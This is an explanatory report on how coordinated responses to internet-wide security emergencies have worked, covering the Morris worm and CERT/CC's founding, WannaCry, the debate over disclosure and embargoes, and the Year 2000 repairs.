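# Industry coalitions and internet-wide security emergencies, from the Morris worm to flaws found by AI

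## What must be done in an internet-wide security emergency, and who can do it?

An internet-wide security emergency is a threat that reaches machines in many countries at once, either because they all run the same flawed software or because the same malicious program has infected them. Nobody runs the internet as a whole, so nobody can end such an emergency alone. Companies and volunteers write the software, other organisations manage the internet's names and addresses, and millions of people and institutions own the machines. Several times since 1988, groups of companies, researchers and volunteers have organised a response among themselves.

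Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from five episodes. In 1988, after the Morris worm spread through the internet, the US defence research agency DARPA funded the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a standing incident response team that receives reports of attacks and flaws and coordinates the response. In the late 1990s companies and governments searched their software for code that would misread the year 2000 and repaired it before the date arrived. In 2009 the Conficker Working Group, an alliance of software firms, researchers and the organisations that run domain names, blocked the names that a worm's author could have used to send orders to millions of infected machines. Since the late 2000s companies, police forces and courts have carried out takedowns, operations that cut criminals off from the networks of hijacked machines they control. In 2014 the maintainers of OpenSSL,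 the encryption software that much of the web relied on, repaired the Heartbleed flaw, and everyone who used OpenSSL then had to update their own copy. In 2026 AI systems began to find software flaws in bulk, and it is unclear how much of the earlier experience still applies.

### The basic terms

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that an attacker can use. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) uses the word more broadly, to include bad configuration and design decisions. An exploit is code or a method that makes use of a vulnerability, and a patch is a change to the software that removes it. The company that sells a program normally writes its patches. For open-source programs, whose code anyone may read and reuse, this is done by a maintainer, a person or team responsible for the program and often unpaid. A patch protects a machine only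 after someone installs it.

A worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine by itself. A botnet is a network of infected machines that take orders from one operator, who sends orders or updates through a command channel. That channel often relies on a domain name, a readable address such as example.com, which the domain name system (DNS) translates into the numerical address of a server. A registry runs all the names under one ending, such as .com or .cn, and registrars sell individual names to the public. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the naming system worldwide, has binding contracts with the registries and registrars of endings such as .com, but it has much less control over country endings such as .cn.

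Defenders could easily block a botnet that depended on one domain name. Many botnet authors therefore build in an algorithm that generates a new batch of gibberish names from the current date, as the trade news site Domain Incite explains. The operator runs the same algorithm to learn which name to register next. Defenders who take the malware apart can run the algorithm too. If they register a name first, they can point it to a sinkhole, a server of their own that receives the infected machines' traffic. This lets them count the machines and keeps the operator from reaching them, but it doesn't remove the malware.

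### One flaw from discovery to repair

WannaCry, a worm that struck in May 2017, involved most of these things within a few months. It exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. The attackers used exploits stolen from the US National Security Agency, according to Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March. On 15 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an exploit for the same flaw, according to the US criminal complaint quoted in emptywheel's *In media res*. By then the patch had been available for a month to anyone with a supported version of Windows. Microsoft did not at first release patches for versions it no longer supported, such as Windows XP.

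On Friday 12 May the worm began to spread, encrypting files and demanding a ransom in Bitcoin. *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's National Audit Office, reports that the attack affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run the health service's hospitals and other services.

Marcus Hutchins, a researcher who writes as MalwareTech, got home at about half past two that afternoon, obtained a copy of the worm from a colleague and ran it on a test machine. It looked up a domain name that nobody owned. Without knowing what the name was for, he registered it and pointed it to his sinkhole, as he had done with several thousand others in the previous year. The worm was written to try to connect to that domain and shut down if it succeeded, so the registration stopped it from locking new machines worldwide. He confirmed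 this by blocking the connection on his test machine, which the worm then encrypted. In *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), he guesses that the check was a clumsy way to detect analysts' test systems, some of which answer for every domain name.

None of this repaired the vulnerable machines. The attackers could delete the check and start again, as Hutchins warned the next day, and every unpatched machine would be as open as before. Microsoft took the unusual step of issuing a patch for Windows XP as well, but owners still had to install the patches.

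### Four tasks, and who holds the means for each

An internet-wide security emergency calls for four kinds of work: finding and analysing the threat, containing it, fixing affected systems, and catching those responsible. These require different powers, which different people hold.

Private researchers do much of the work of finding and analysing threats because it requires only skill and a sample of the malware or a copy of the software, not anyone's permission. On the day of WannaCry, Hutchins sent his copy of the worm to an analyst at Cisco's Talos team who had asked for it. He first learned that the domain registration had halted the worm from a tweet by Darien Huss of the security firm Proofpoint, and then ran his own test to check. Governments also contributed. Hutchins first saw the scale of the attack on a British threat-sharing platform, and he credits the UK's National Cyber Security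 Centre with the information that let him identify the malware.

Containment means stopping a threat from growing or being used while the affected machines remain vulnerable or infected. It depends on finding a control point, a place where a few parties can block or change something for the whole internet. Hutchins was lucky that his control point was a single unclaimed domain name, which he could buy. When a botnet generates names by the hundred, the control point is the registry. Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *Improving the Workflow of Fighting Botnets* describes the tradeoff a registry faces. It can reserve the generated names so that nobody can register them, which is quick and needs no court order. But investigators can point only registered names to a sinkhole, and without a sinkhole they lose much of their chance to study the botnet and trace its operator.

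ICANN's contracts, in the clauses reproduced in TLD Risk's *Domain Abuse*, require registrars and registries to act promptly when they have evidence that somebody is using a registered name for abuse. Most of the names that a botnet will try next month are not yet registered, so on a plain reading those clauses do not cover them. Registries that block such names in advance are doing more than the clauses require.

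When an attack has no command channel to cut, the companies that carry or host traffic have to contain it. A cloud firm can filter attack traffic before it reaches a customer's vulnerable server. Internet providers can block an entire type of connection, and they can usually match an IP address in a sinkhole's log to a customer, which the sinkhole's operators cannot do.

Remediation, the repair or cleaning of infected or vulnerable machines, has no control point of this kind. The software maker writes the patch once, but every owner must install it. FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), from an international association of incident response teams, lists reasons why owners delay, including fear that an update will break something, the time that testing takes, old versions for which no patch exists, and not knowing which components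 a system contains. Most of the infected devices in the English health service ran a supported version of Windows for which Microsoft had a patch. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had sent out critical alerts in March and April, and none of the 88 trusts it had assessed on site had passed. The National Audit Office reports that it had no power to make any of them act. Outsiders have even less power, since entering a stranger's computer without permission is a crime in most countries, even to repair it. The defenders could only pass on warnings. Hutchins sent his sinkhole data to the National Cyber Security Centre for British victims, and the FBI and the non-profit Shadowserver helped to notify the rest.

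Governments must catch those responsible, because companies can supply evidence but cannot compel testimony, seize property or arrest anyone. The U.S. Department of Justice announced charges in September 2018, nearly sixteen months after WannaCry, in *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*. According to the Associated Press report in PBS NewsHour's *North Korean programmer charged in Sony hack, WannaCry attack* (2018), the man charged, Park Jin Hyok, was thought to be in North Korea, which would put him out of reach of an American court.

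### Coordinated disclosure and the embargo

Defenders do best when they learn of a flaw before attackers do. In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw first tells only those who can fix it, and publishes it after a fix or a deadline. Those told agree to keep the flaw secret for a period called the embargo. In an internet survey of about 400 security researchers that FIRST cites, 92 per cent followed some form of coordinated disclosure and 4 per cent published everything immediately.

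Who is told about a flaw first depends on who must act first. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* puts the people who will write the patch first, because everybody else is waiting for them. Companies that build the flawed component into their own products can be told later, and so can the owners of affected machines, most of whom learn of the flaw when the public does. Infrastructure firms are sometimes told earlier, if they can protect others before a patch exists or if the flaw threatens the systems that will distribute the patch.

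A recent case followed this order closely. According to the timeline in React (2025), Lachlan Davidson reported a flaw in React, a widely used code library for building websites, on 29 November 2025. The flaw, nicknamed React2Shell, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Meta's researchers confirmed it the next day. On 1 December the team had a fix and began working with hosting firms, and on 3 December it published both the fix and the flaw. Several big providers had filters running by then, according to CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel’s sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell*. Attacks began within hours, according to Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief*, and the security firm GreyNoise later counted more than 8.1 million attempts.

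Early notice therefore greatly helped those who got it. A company that ran its own server, with no large host in front of it, learned of the flaw on 3 December, at the same time as the attackers. Who got early notice depended partly on who knew whom. Talha Tariq, the technology chief of the hosting firm Vercel, called the security heads he knew at Google, Microsoft, Amazon and elsewhere. He told CyberScoop that the industry needs a more lasting arrangement.

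Telling more people would be fairer but riskier. If each of *n* parties has the same independent chance *p* of leaking, the probability that the secret holds is (1 − *p*)^*n*. In CERT/CC's example, where each party has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking, ten parties keep the secret 99 per cent of the time, a hundred about 90 per cent, and a thousand only 37 per cent. A thousand is realistic, since CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors about the 2021 flaws in Log4j, a logging component built into a vast range of products. With that many parties, the formula gives about a 19 per cent chance of no leak. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an illustration, and real leaks are hardly independent of one another, but with any fixed chance per party, the probability of keeping the secret falls as more parties are told.

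Telling too few people about a flaw can also leave other products exposed to it. Httpoxy, a flaw common to many web-server programs, was first found in 2001 and rediscovered repeatedly over the following years. FIRST notes that nobody checked systematically which other products shared it until an exploit turned up in real use in 2016.

CERT/CC prefers short embargoes because the risk grows with time, however many parties are involved. Openwall, which hosts the private list where Linux distributors share unpublished flaws, allows at most 14 days. In early 2026, one embargo on the list lasted 11.7 days and another slightly exceeded the limit. GNOME (2026), the desktop software project, cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported from August 2026. CPANSec's *Revised disclosure delay* halves the default for Perl's shared code library to 14 days, though maintainers may ask for more.

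### What "faster" could mean

The best-known support for the claim that industry acted faster than governments in these emergencies comes from Conficker. Route Fifty's *Is government the odd man out in cyber defense?* (2011) reported on a study of the working group, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, which concluded that the group was a model for cyber defence and that the federal government had contributed little. One participant described the official effort as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". But the people interviewed disagreed about what the government should have been doing, and some thought the private sector was better able to manage the effort. Because nobody had defined the government's role, it is hard to say that it acted late. The FBI and the department were also members of the group, so the response was not purely an industry effort.

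The speed of a response can be measured in at least three ways: the time to a first working analysis, the time to first containment, and the share of affected machines that owners had repaired by a given date. A response can do well on one measure and badly on another. By the Conficker Working Group's own account, reported in iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*, containment succeeded while millions of machines stayed infected. Microsoft released its patch 59 days before WannaCry appeared, which is a good record for the software maker but does not show how many owners had installed it.

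Who acted first against WannaCry, and by how much, depends on which moments are compared. The National Audit Office dates the end of its spread to the evening of 12 May. By Hutchins's account, he registered the domain name that afternoon and took hours to discover what effect this had. NHS England declared a major incident at 4 p.m. and started its emergency plan at 6:45 p.m.

The share of machines repaired is even harder to measure, because often the only count comes from a sinkhole. After the WannaCry attack, 21 more English trusts turned out to have contacted the worm's domain name without being locked out of their devices. NHS England does not know which of them were infected after Hutchins disarmed the worm and which may have been uninfected, with their own security staff looking up the domain.

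## Why was the CERT Coordination Center created, and what could it not do?

CERT/CC was created because of the Morris worm and the confusion that followed it. In 1988 the internet was a research network of about 60,000 computers on more than 500 separately run networks, and no organisation was responsible for its security. GAO (1989), the auditing office of the US Congress, found that people who noticed the worm did not know whom to tell, or how. Researchers, mostly at universities, stopped it at most sites in about two days, but they lost much of that time because they could not reach one another.

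### The Morris worm

The worm's author, Robert Morris, was a computer science graduate student who meant it as a harmless experiment, according to *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), a history of incident response teams. The worm attacked VAX and Sun-3 computers running versions of the Unix operating system derived from Berkeley's, and could break into them in four ways.

The worm exploited flaws in two programs. Sendmail, which delivered electronic mail, had a debugging feature that let a remote machine send it programs to run. Fingerd, which answered requests for a user's full name or telephone extension, read each request into a fixed space in memory without checking its length. An overlong request could overwrite the address at which the machine would resume work, so the sender could choose what the machine did next. The worm also guessed passwords. On local networks,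 many machines let users of neighbouring machines log in without a password, so the worm could often spread from one infected computer to the rest. It altered no files, but it copied itself repeatedly until an infected machine could do little else.

*With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), written by two members of the MIT group that took the worm's code apart, has the fullest timetable. According to Cornell's mail logs, the worm was launched at 5:02 p.m. Eastern time on Wednesday 2 November. Cliff Stoll of Harvard believed that it had started from a machine at MIT. It reached Stanford at about 9 p.m., Berkeley at 11 and the research institute SRI at midnight. At MIT's Media Lab, Pascal Chesnais mistook the strange processes for a runaway local program, and his group killed them and went out for dinner. Once they had worked out that the worm was arriving by mail, they shut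 the mail service down. At 3:10 a.m. Chesnais told the lab's users that mail would stay off until someone found a way to kill the worm and to spread the news without email.

### How the fixes travelled

Peter Yee of NASA's Ames Research Center posted the first warning to a mailing list at 2:28 a.m. on Thursday. About an hour later, Andy Sudduth of Harvard anonymously posted three steps that would keep the worm from spreading, including a repair to fingerd. His message did almost no good because it was delayed. Eichin and Rochlis write that it waited 20 hours at a relay computer and took another six to reach MIT, but the mail headers they print imply a delay of just over two days, with arrival at 5:59 on Saturday morning.

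Keith Bostic of Berkeley posted the first fix, which closed the hole in sendmail, at 5:58 a.m. on Thursday, thirteen hours after the worm's launch. He also advised people to rename their compiler, the program that turns source code into a form a machine can run. The worm had to compile part of itself on every machine it entered, so renaming the compiler also protected against entry routes he did not yet know about.

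One of those ways was fingerd, and several people discovered it separately. Ed Wang of Berkeley worked it out at about 8 a.m. and emailed a colleague, who did not read the message until the crisis was over. At about 6 p.m. Ron Hoffmann of MIT saw the worm attacking from a machine whose sendmail was already safe, running under a user name that only the finger service used. Bill Sommerfeld, who worked at MIT and Apollo Computer, guessed how the flaw worked and tested the idea with a harmless exploit that made the attacked program send back the word "Bozo!". Two other researchers told Bostic and Eugene Spafford of Purdue University about the flaw at about the same time, but in the rush the discovery went unrecognised. Bostic posted a repaired fingerd at 10:18 p.m., 29 hours after the launch and 14 after Wang's discovery.

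Many sites had meanwhile cut themselves off. The Defense Communications Agency closed the gateways between the military and research networks at 11:30 a.m. on Thursday and kept them closed for almost a day. Disconnecting kept the worm out but also prevented fixes from getting through. GAO reports that staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting advice on repairs and, with no Unix expert on site, struggled to tell which fix was reliable. Almost a month later, some sites had still not reconnected. This probably explains why GAO describes the worm as gone from most sites by Friday evening, while Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* describes connections disrupted for many days.

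MIT and Berkeley never cut their outside connections, and a mailing list called phage, which Spafford set up on Thursday evening, carried messages in close to real time. Slayton and Clarke's statement that the internet ground to a halt is therefore too strong. People did much of their other communication by telephone, with no good way to check who was calling. When the MIT group called Berkeley at 5:45 on Friday morning to exchange code, they struggled to convince the person who answered that they were not the worm's author. They gave him a number he could look up in the network's own directory, but he never called back.

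The MIT group spent that night translating the worm back into readable source code and watching a live copy on an isolated test network. By Friday noon they could tell the press that the worm did not try to destroy data. This mattered for public calm and for anyone still cleaning machines, but Berkeley had already posted fixes for both software flaws.

### Where the figure of 6,000 comes from

Most accounts of the worm give a figure of 6,000 infected machines. On Thursday evening a Boston television crew interviewed two MIT officials, who said that the internet had 60,000 computers and estimated that the worm had infected 10 per cent of MIT's 2,000. Eichin and Rochlis call that rate "a pure guess". Reporters applied the 10 per cent to the whole internet and got 6,000, and some then wrote "at least 6,000".

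The calculation assumes that every site had the same share of vulnerable machines as MIT, and there is no reason to think they did. No organisation had the job of counting. GAO reported that a Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network estimated between 1,000 and 3,000 infected machines, but it still used "up to 6,000" in its own summary. A Stanford researcher reported that the worm had reached most of the campus's roughly 2,500 Unix machines. If that is right, more than 1,000 machines were infected at Stanford alone, and the lower end of the Harvard estimate is too low. The evidence supports nothing more precise than "thousands", the word Spafford uses.

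### What DARPA set up

On 8 November the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, held a review in Baltimore. More than 75 people attended over the day, including people from universities, laboratories, the FBI and the CIA. According to GAO, they concluded that university experts had done most of the work and that government staff had played a small part. Eichin and Rochlis noticed that no software vendor had come. They also doubted that the recommendations would have much effect, though they sounded sensible.

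One recommendation did lead to action. The network's main users wanted a central place to report problems and get solutions. In the meeting's papers, *Post Mortem of 3 November Attack*, the participants also asked for a quick response team with shared analysis tools. The papers also describe a legal difficulty. A recent law had made the standards agency NIST responsible for unclassified computer systems and the NSA responsible for classified ones, and the proposals covered both. That may be part of why DARPA, which had created the internet's first network and answered to neither agency, acted first.

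DARPA turned to the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh that the Defense Department already funded. Slayton and Clarke call the arrangement "a handshake agreement". Richard Pethia, a manager at the institute, took charge. The Defense Department announced the new centre on 6 December, 34 days after the worm's launch, and the first call came in that night. By the end of the first week Pethia had found four colleagues to work on it part-time.

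CERT/CC is only partly an example of private initiative. The researchers who fought the worm organised themselves, but CERT/CC was federally funded from the start. DARPA expected to fund it for three to five years, until its users valued it enough to support it some other way. Its staff, however, were university employees who depended on the goodwill of people outside government. More than 100 specialists agreed to be on call for problems in their fields.

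### A hotline without authority

The centre's mission was to be "a reliable, trusted, 24 hour, single point of contact for computer emergencies". Staff took shifts answering the telephone and email, wrote down what people told them and passed it to someone with the right knowledge. Some had never worked in security. Georgia Killcrece, Pethia's administrative assistant, saw how the system ran, decided she could do the work and joined. She later became a leader in helping other countries and organisations start response teams.

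During the worm outbreak, people trusted one another because they already knew each other. Callers to the hotline had to trust an institution instead, and this mattered a great deal for reports of flaws. Most vendors kept their source code secret, so a researcher who found a flaw usually could not fix it and needed the vendor to act. CERT/CC took the report, passed it to the vendor and published an advisory telling users what to do.

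The vendors had reasons to be slow. One vendor told GAO that a single fix required about twelve patches because it sold several kinds of computer running several versions of Unix, and that sending a patch to thousands of customers could cost millions of dollars. It also did not know who all its customers were. More than a month after the worm, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied patches for sendmail and fingerd.

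A second set of attacks, while CERT/CC was starting up, showed how little a go-between could do about this. Intruders broke into Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the research company Mitre and other sites through a flaw in a file-transfer program. Berkeley had sent out a patch in October. Livermore had applied it where it could, but the vendor of its other machines had not yet produced one for them. Mitre had installed Berkeley's patch on many of its computers, but not on the one the intruders entered.

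CERT/CC could not have compelled the vendor or Mitre to act. GAO wrote that CERT/CC "has no authority" and can only make recommendations. GAO did not think such centres would be enough, and wanted the president's science adviser to set up a group of federal agencies to make security policy for the whole internet, including one on fixes for software flaws.

### The WANK worm and FIRST

CERT/CC served the internet, but other networks had their own machines and protocols. DARPA planned for each network to have its own team. In the summer of 1989, CERT/CC and NIST held a first workshop for such teams, and 79 people registered.

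A few months later a worm called WANK, for Worms Against Nuclear Killers, infected computers around the world on DECnet, one of these other networks. Researchers at different sites analysed it independently, and their small mistakes made their descriptions differ so much that they did not realise they were dealing with the same worm. Responders said afterwards that they would have moved faster with a way to share information "among trusted individuals". A year after the Morris worm, several teams existed but had no dependable connection with one another.

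In 1990 CERT/CC and ten other response teams formed the "CERT System". Nine of the eleven were US government agencies, and the only foreign member was the French part of a space-research network. Many responders wanted national or regional systems and disliked a name that put the Pittsburgh-based CERT/CC at the centre, so in 1992 the group became the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or FIRST. To join, a team needed a nomination from an existing member and the approval of two-thirds of the steering committee. It also had to explain whom it served and how it kept messages secure.

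Membership still depended on personal contacts, and growth abroad was slow. When NIST publicly announced FIRST in 1993, five of its 21 teams were outside the United States, all in Europe. CERT/CC staff worked hard to help foreign teams start, partly because hackers abroad were attacking American networks.

Australia's team had less government support than CERT/CC when it started. In 1992 hackers used computers at three Australian universities to attack government sites in the US and Europe. NASA paid part of the cost of Australia's network connection, so the universities risked losing money if they could not stop the attacks. They stopped the hackers and asked the Australian government for money to set up a permanent team. The government refused, but the universities set up the team anyway on a very small budget. It began work in March 1993 with a lot of help from CERT/CC.

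### The dispute over publishing flaws

People had argued about how much to publish since the week of the Morris worm. The MIT group explained in detail how the worm worked but kept its reconstructed source code private, because anyone could have added a destructive line or two and released it again. On 9 November 1988 Rich Kulawiec of Purdue made a cruder machine translation of the worm available. The National Computer Security Center telephoned the university to get it removed, and it was deleted after a call to Purdue's president. Eichin and Rochlis of the MIT group thought the agency's concern was misplaced, since any infected site could easily have produced the same file.

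CERT/CC was cautious about disclosing flaws. It issued advisories only for those it judged particularly serious, as IT World Canada's *U.S. centre steps up disclosure of security holes* explains. It might never publish anything about a lesser flaw that a researcher reported, and vendors had no deadline for finishing a patch. By 2000 many people in the field believed that the centre was withholding a great deal, according to Russ Cooper, a security expert quoted in Government Technology.

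Supporters of full disclosure thought that flaws should be published in detail, exploits included, so that owners could protect themselves and vendors would feel some pressure. Their main forum was Bugtraq, a public mailing list. It was running by October 1994, when Eichin (1994) joined and told readers where to find the MIT paper on the worm. A researcher tired of waiting for CERT/CC could publish there the same day. GAO had already warned in 1989 that intruders can also learn from a widely published fix where the hole is, and then try to exploit it before others install the fix.

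CERT/CC replied on Bugtraq on 3 October with *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000). From 9 October, the centre would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. It allowed exceptions, such as publishing sooner if attackers were already using a flaw, or later if the repair required a change to an established standard (CERT/CC, 2000). The centre conceded that 45 days was "a pretty tough deadline for a large organization to meet" (Route Fifty, 2000).

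The center still refused to publish exploits, arguing that they help far fewer people than attackers harm with them. Allan Paller, of the security training body SANS, objected to the waiting period, telling Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days". His objection is strongest for flaws that attackers have already found, which the exceptions covered only if somebody noticed the attacks. For flaws that attackers had not found, the 45 days worked as an ordinary embargo.

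The rule also gave the centre some influence over vendors for the first time. The centre could not order a vendor to write a patch, but it could decide when the vendor's customers would learn of the flaw. It had no such influence over the customers, who could still ignore its advisories after 2000. The rule is still part of CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, although others have since chosen longer or shorter deadlines.

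### CERT/CC in 2026

CERT/CC is still part of the Software Engineering Institute and still coordinates the response to flaws that affect several vendors at once. A typical case is its notice of 16 November, *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (2026). Apple's file system treats certain different spellings, such as "ß" and "ss", as the same file name, while several archiving and packaging programs compare names byte by byte. An attacker can use the other spelling to get past a program's checks and overwrite a protected file. Somebody had to notify all the vendors because many of their products contained the same mistake.

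Since 2020 the centre has done this work on a web platform called VINCE, where the finder and all the affected vendors can talk in one place. Before that, its staff relayed messages between them. The change made communication faster, and CERT/CC says it reduced the need for a coordinator to moderate.

The US government still funds CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *Renewed Mission* announced in 2025 that the Defense Department had renewed the university's contract to run the institute for five more years. The contract runs to June 2030 and is worth at most $1.5 billion, according to ExecutiveGov, but that covers the whole institute, not just CERT/CC. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency created much later, sponsors the centre's disclosure work.

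On 17 September 2026 CISA brought part of that work in-house by opening VINCE-NT, a platform it hosts and manages itself, which will replace the original (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). According to the notice on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, people may still contact the centre and use the old portal, but since 17 November anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has had to send it through VINCE-NT, and the agency handles those cases directly.

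## Did companies fix the Year 2000 problem on their own?

Companies did and paid for most of the Year 2000 repairs, but governments helped by pressing them to start, collecting reports on their progress and changing the law so that they could share information with less fear of lawsuits. CERT/CC could tell the owners of machines about a flaw but could not make them act. The Year 2000 repairs also depended on owners, in far larger numbers, and this time most of the large ones acted. Unlike the people who fought the Morris worm, they knew the date of the emergency years ahead, and no attacker could change it.

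### The defect and its repairs

In the 1960s and 1970s computer memory was expensive, so programmers recorded years as two digits, such as 65 for 1965. Most assumed somebody would replace their programs before the century ended. The shortcut works as long as both dates in a calculation fall in the same century. For a woman born in 1965, a payroll program running in 1999 subtracts 65 from 99 and gets her age, 34. In 2000 it subtracts 65 from 00 and gets −65. The program may then stop, reject her record, or drop the minus sign and treat her as a 65-year-old due a pension. Similarly, a credit card that expires in "00" can appear to have expired in 1900.

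One of the two main ways to repair this was to widen the date field to four digits, which cures the fault but means converting the stored records and changing every program that reads them. If programmers missed one, the programs could no longer read each other's data. This happened at the US Energy Department's Oak Ridge site, in the system that accounts for nuclear material. *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (Willemssen, 2000), GAO's testimony to Congress, reports that part of the software began to write four-digit years into its file identifiers after midnight, while the part that transferred the files still expected two digits. Staff moved the data on magnetic tape until they had fixed the fault.

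The cheaper repair, called windowing, keeps the two-digit years and adds a rule for reading them. If the "pivot year" is 30, the program reads 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029, and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. It then calculates the woman's age correctly. But the window covers only a hundred years, so a man born in 1925 now seems to have been born in 2025, and in 2030 the original fault returns. Two programs with different pivots will also disagree. If one uses 30 and the other 50, the first reads "40" as 1940 and the second as 2040. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, warned of both dangers. It also reported that most of the fixes made outside the United States were cruder still, because operators had only set their computers' clocks back and would have to make a permanent repair later.

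### How an organisation repaired its systems

*A Call for Action* (1998), a Canadian report, recommended that every business leader adopt a formal plan at once. The plan should cover an inventory of all systems, an assessment of each, conversion or replacement, testing, contingency plans, and the readiness of key partners.

Compiling the inventory was difficult. Most organisations had never had a complete one, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), the body that linked national repair efforts, and the US Defense Department did not know how many essential systems it ran. With a list, managers could decide what to repair first, what to replace and what to switch off. Many found duplicate systems to merge or scrap. The US government gave priority to the services the public would miss most, and named a lead agency for each of 43 programmes, such as food stamps and Medicare.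 In August 1997, 19 per cent of its essential systems were ready for the new century. By October 1999, agencies reported that 99 per cent were ready.

Testing began with single programs and ended with whole transactions between organisations. Testing mattered because a repair could introduce new errors. When the telephone company Ameritech updated its software for the year 2000, the update filled the government pages of the Milwaukee directory with mistakes. Ameritech agreed to reprint the pages and deliver them by hand.

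Contingency plans covered whatever the repairs had missed. Guam had not replaced the computers that handled food stamps and several other benefits in time, so staff processed those benefits by hand. A power station in Kazakhstan had no money for new systems, and its operators had to control 250 devices by hand at each power unit.

No company could finish this work alone, because a bank that had repaired its own computers still needed electricity, telephones and other banks. Wall Street firms therefore ran joint tests in 1999, trading with one another as if it were already 2000. Major banks and exchanges tested their connections again over the New Year weekend, before they opened for business. Industries also assessed each other's readiness. The telephone companies assessed the power companies, the banks assessed the telephone companies, and the power companies assessed both. The Senate committee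 thought that publishing these assessments showed how little an industry gained by preparing in isolation.

The electricity and telephone industries also reported on themselves, through trade bodies. The North American Electric Reliability Council passed its members' reports to the Energy Department, and the Network Reliability and Interoperability Council passed its members' reports to the government's communications office. From 28 December to 7 January, these and other reporting bodies were to file twice a day, marking their service green for normal, yellow for reduced and red for seriously reduced. The government could not compel private firms to report every fault, and John Koskinen, who led the federal effort, said on 3 January that some were probably having glitches and not reporting them.

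### Who paid

Each organisation repaired its own systems, using its own programmers or contractors. According to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*, American programmers were so scarce that companies hired programmers from India. This gave outsiders access to systems that only trusted staff had handled before. GAO criticised the Federal Aviation Administration for giving people who were not US citizens access to systems critical to air safety.

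Nobody knows the total cost. The estimates, collected mainly by the Senate committee, differ by a factor of three for the world and more than two for the United States. The earliest comes from an April 1996 House hearing described in the Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem*.

| Who made the estimate | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| House hearing, April 1996 | $30 billion, federal government only | up to $600 billion |
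| US Commerce Department | about $100 billion, government and business | none |
| Gartner Group, a consultancy | $150–225 billion | none |
| International Data Corporation | $134 billion | $320 billion |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center | none | $200 billion, private organisations only |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | none | $500 billion |

One widely used way to estimate the cost of repairs was to count lines of code and allow a dollar for each. In 1996 experts put the cost of repairing large business programs at $1 to $2 a line and expected it to exceed $4 by 1998 as programmers grew scarce. Instead, automated tools cut it to a few cents, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center. A forecast based on the early price would therefore greatly overstate the cost of repairing code in 1999. The totals also include new equipment that companies would have bought anyway a few years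 later.

The federal share is better documented. The Office of Management and Budget put it at $8.34 billion, about a twelfth of the Commerce Department's total for the country. Most of the rest must have come from businesses, so the claim that industry fixed the problem is roughly right about who paid.

### What governments contributed

Government attention came late. Congress held its first hearing on the problem in 1996, and President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, chaired by Koskinen, only on 4 February 1998, less than two years before the deadline. The council set up more than 25 working groups, each covering a sector such as electricity or finance. Federal agencies led the groups, and trade associations took part. According to the Senate committee, there was too little time for top-down regulation of the repairs to be practical, except in industries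 such as finance that the government already regulated closely.

Koskinen relied mostly on persuasion. In Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020), he recalled telling governors, mayors and company presidents that they didn't need to know anything about the problem. They only had to ask "how are we doing on Y2K?" at every senior meeting, and their staff would want some progress to show. Some leaders asked him to come to the meetings too, and he ended up seeing the Secretary of Defense and the mayor of Washington every month.

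Executives needed prodding. In February 1999 the Senate committee complained in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* that many boardrooms still considered the problem a technical matter that did not warrant their attention. The committee wrote hundreds of letters to companies and agencies, partly to let them know that Congress was watching. The Securities and Exchange Commission reminded listed companies that its anti-fraud rules applied to what they told investors about their readiness, and it took action against brokers who failed to report their own readiness. Such regulators could set deadlines for the firms they supervised. The government also gave its own agencies a deadline of March 1999, which some missed.

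Fear of lawsuits discouraged companies from sharing what they knew. If a firm told customers that a product had passed its tests and the product then failed, the statement could become evidence against it. The *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act*, which became law on 19 October 1998, reduced this risk. In most private lawsuits, a plaintiff could no longer use a company's written readiness disclosure to prove that what it said was true. A company was liable for a false statement about readiness only if the plaintiff had clear and convincing evidence that the statement was material and that the company knew it was false, meant to deceive or was reckless. The act also protected companies that passed on another's statement if they made clear that they had not checked it.

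The act also exempted companies' joint work on correcting or avoiding date failures from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, until July 2001. The exemption did not cover boycotts, price-fixing or the division of markets. Agencies could ask companies for information on the understanding that the agencies would not publish it or use it in a civil lawsuit.

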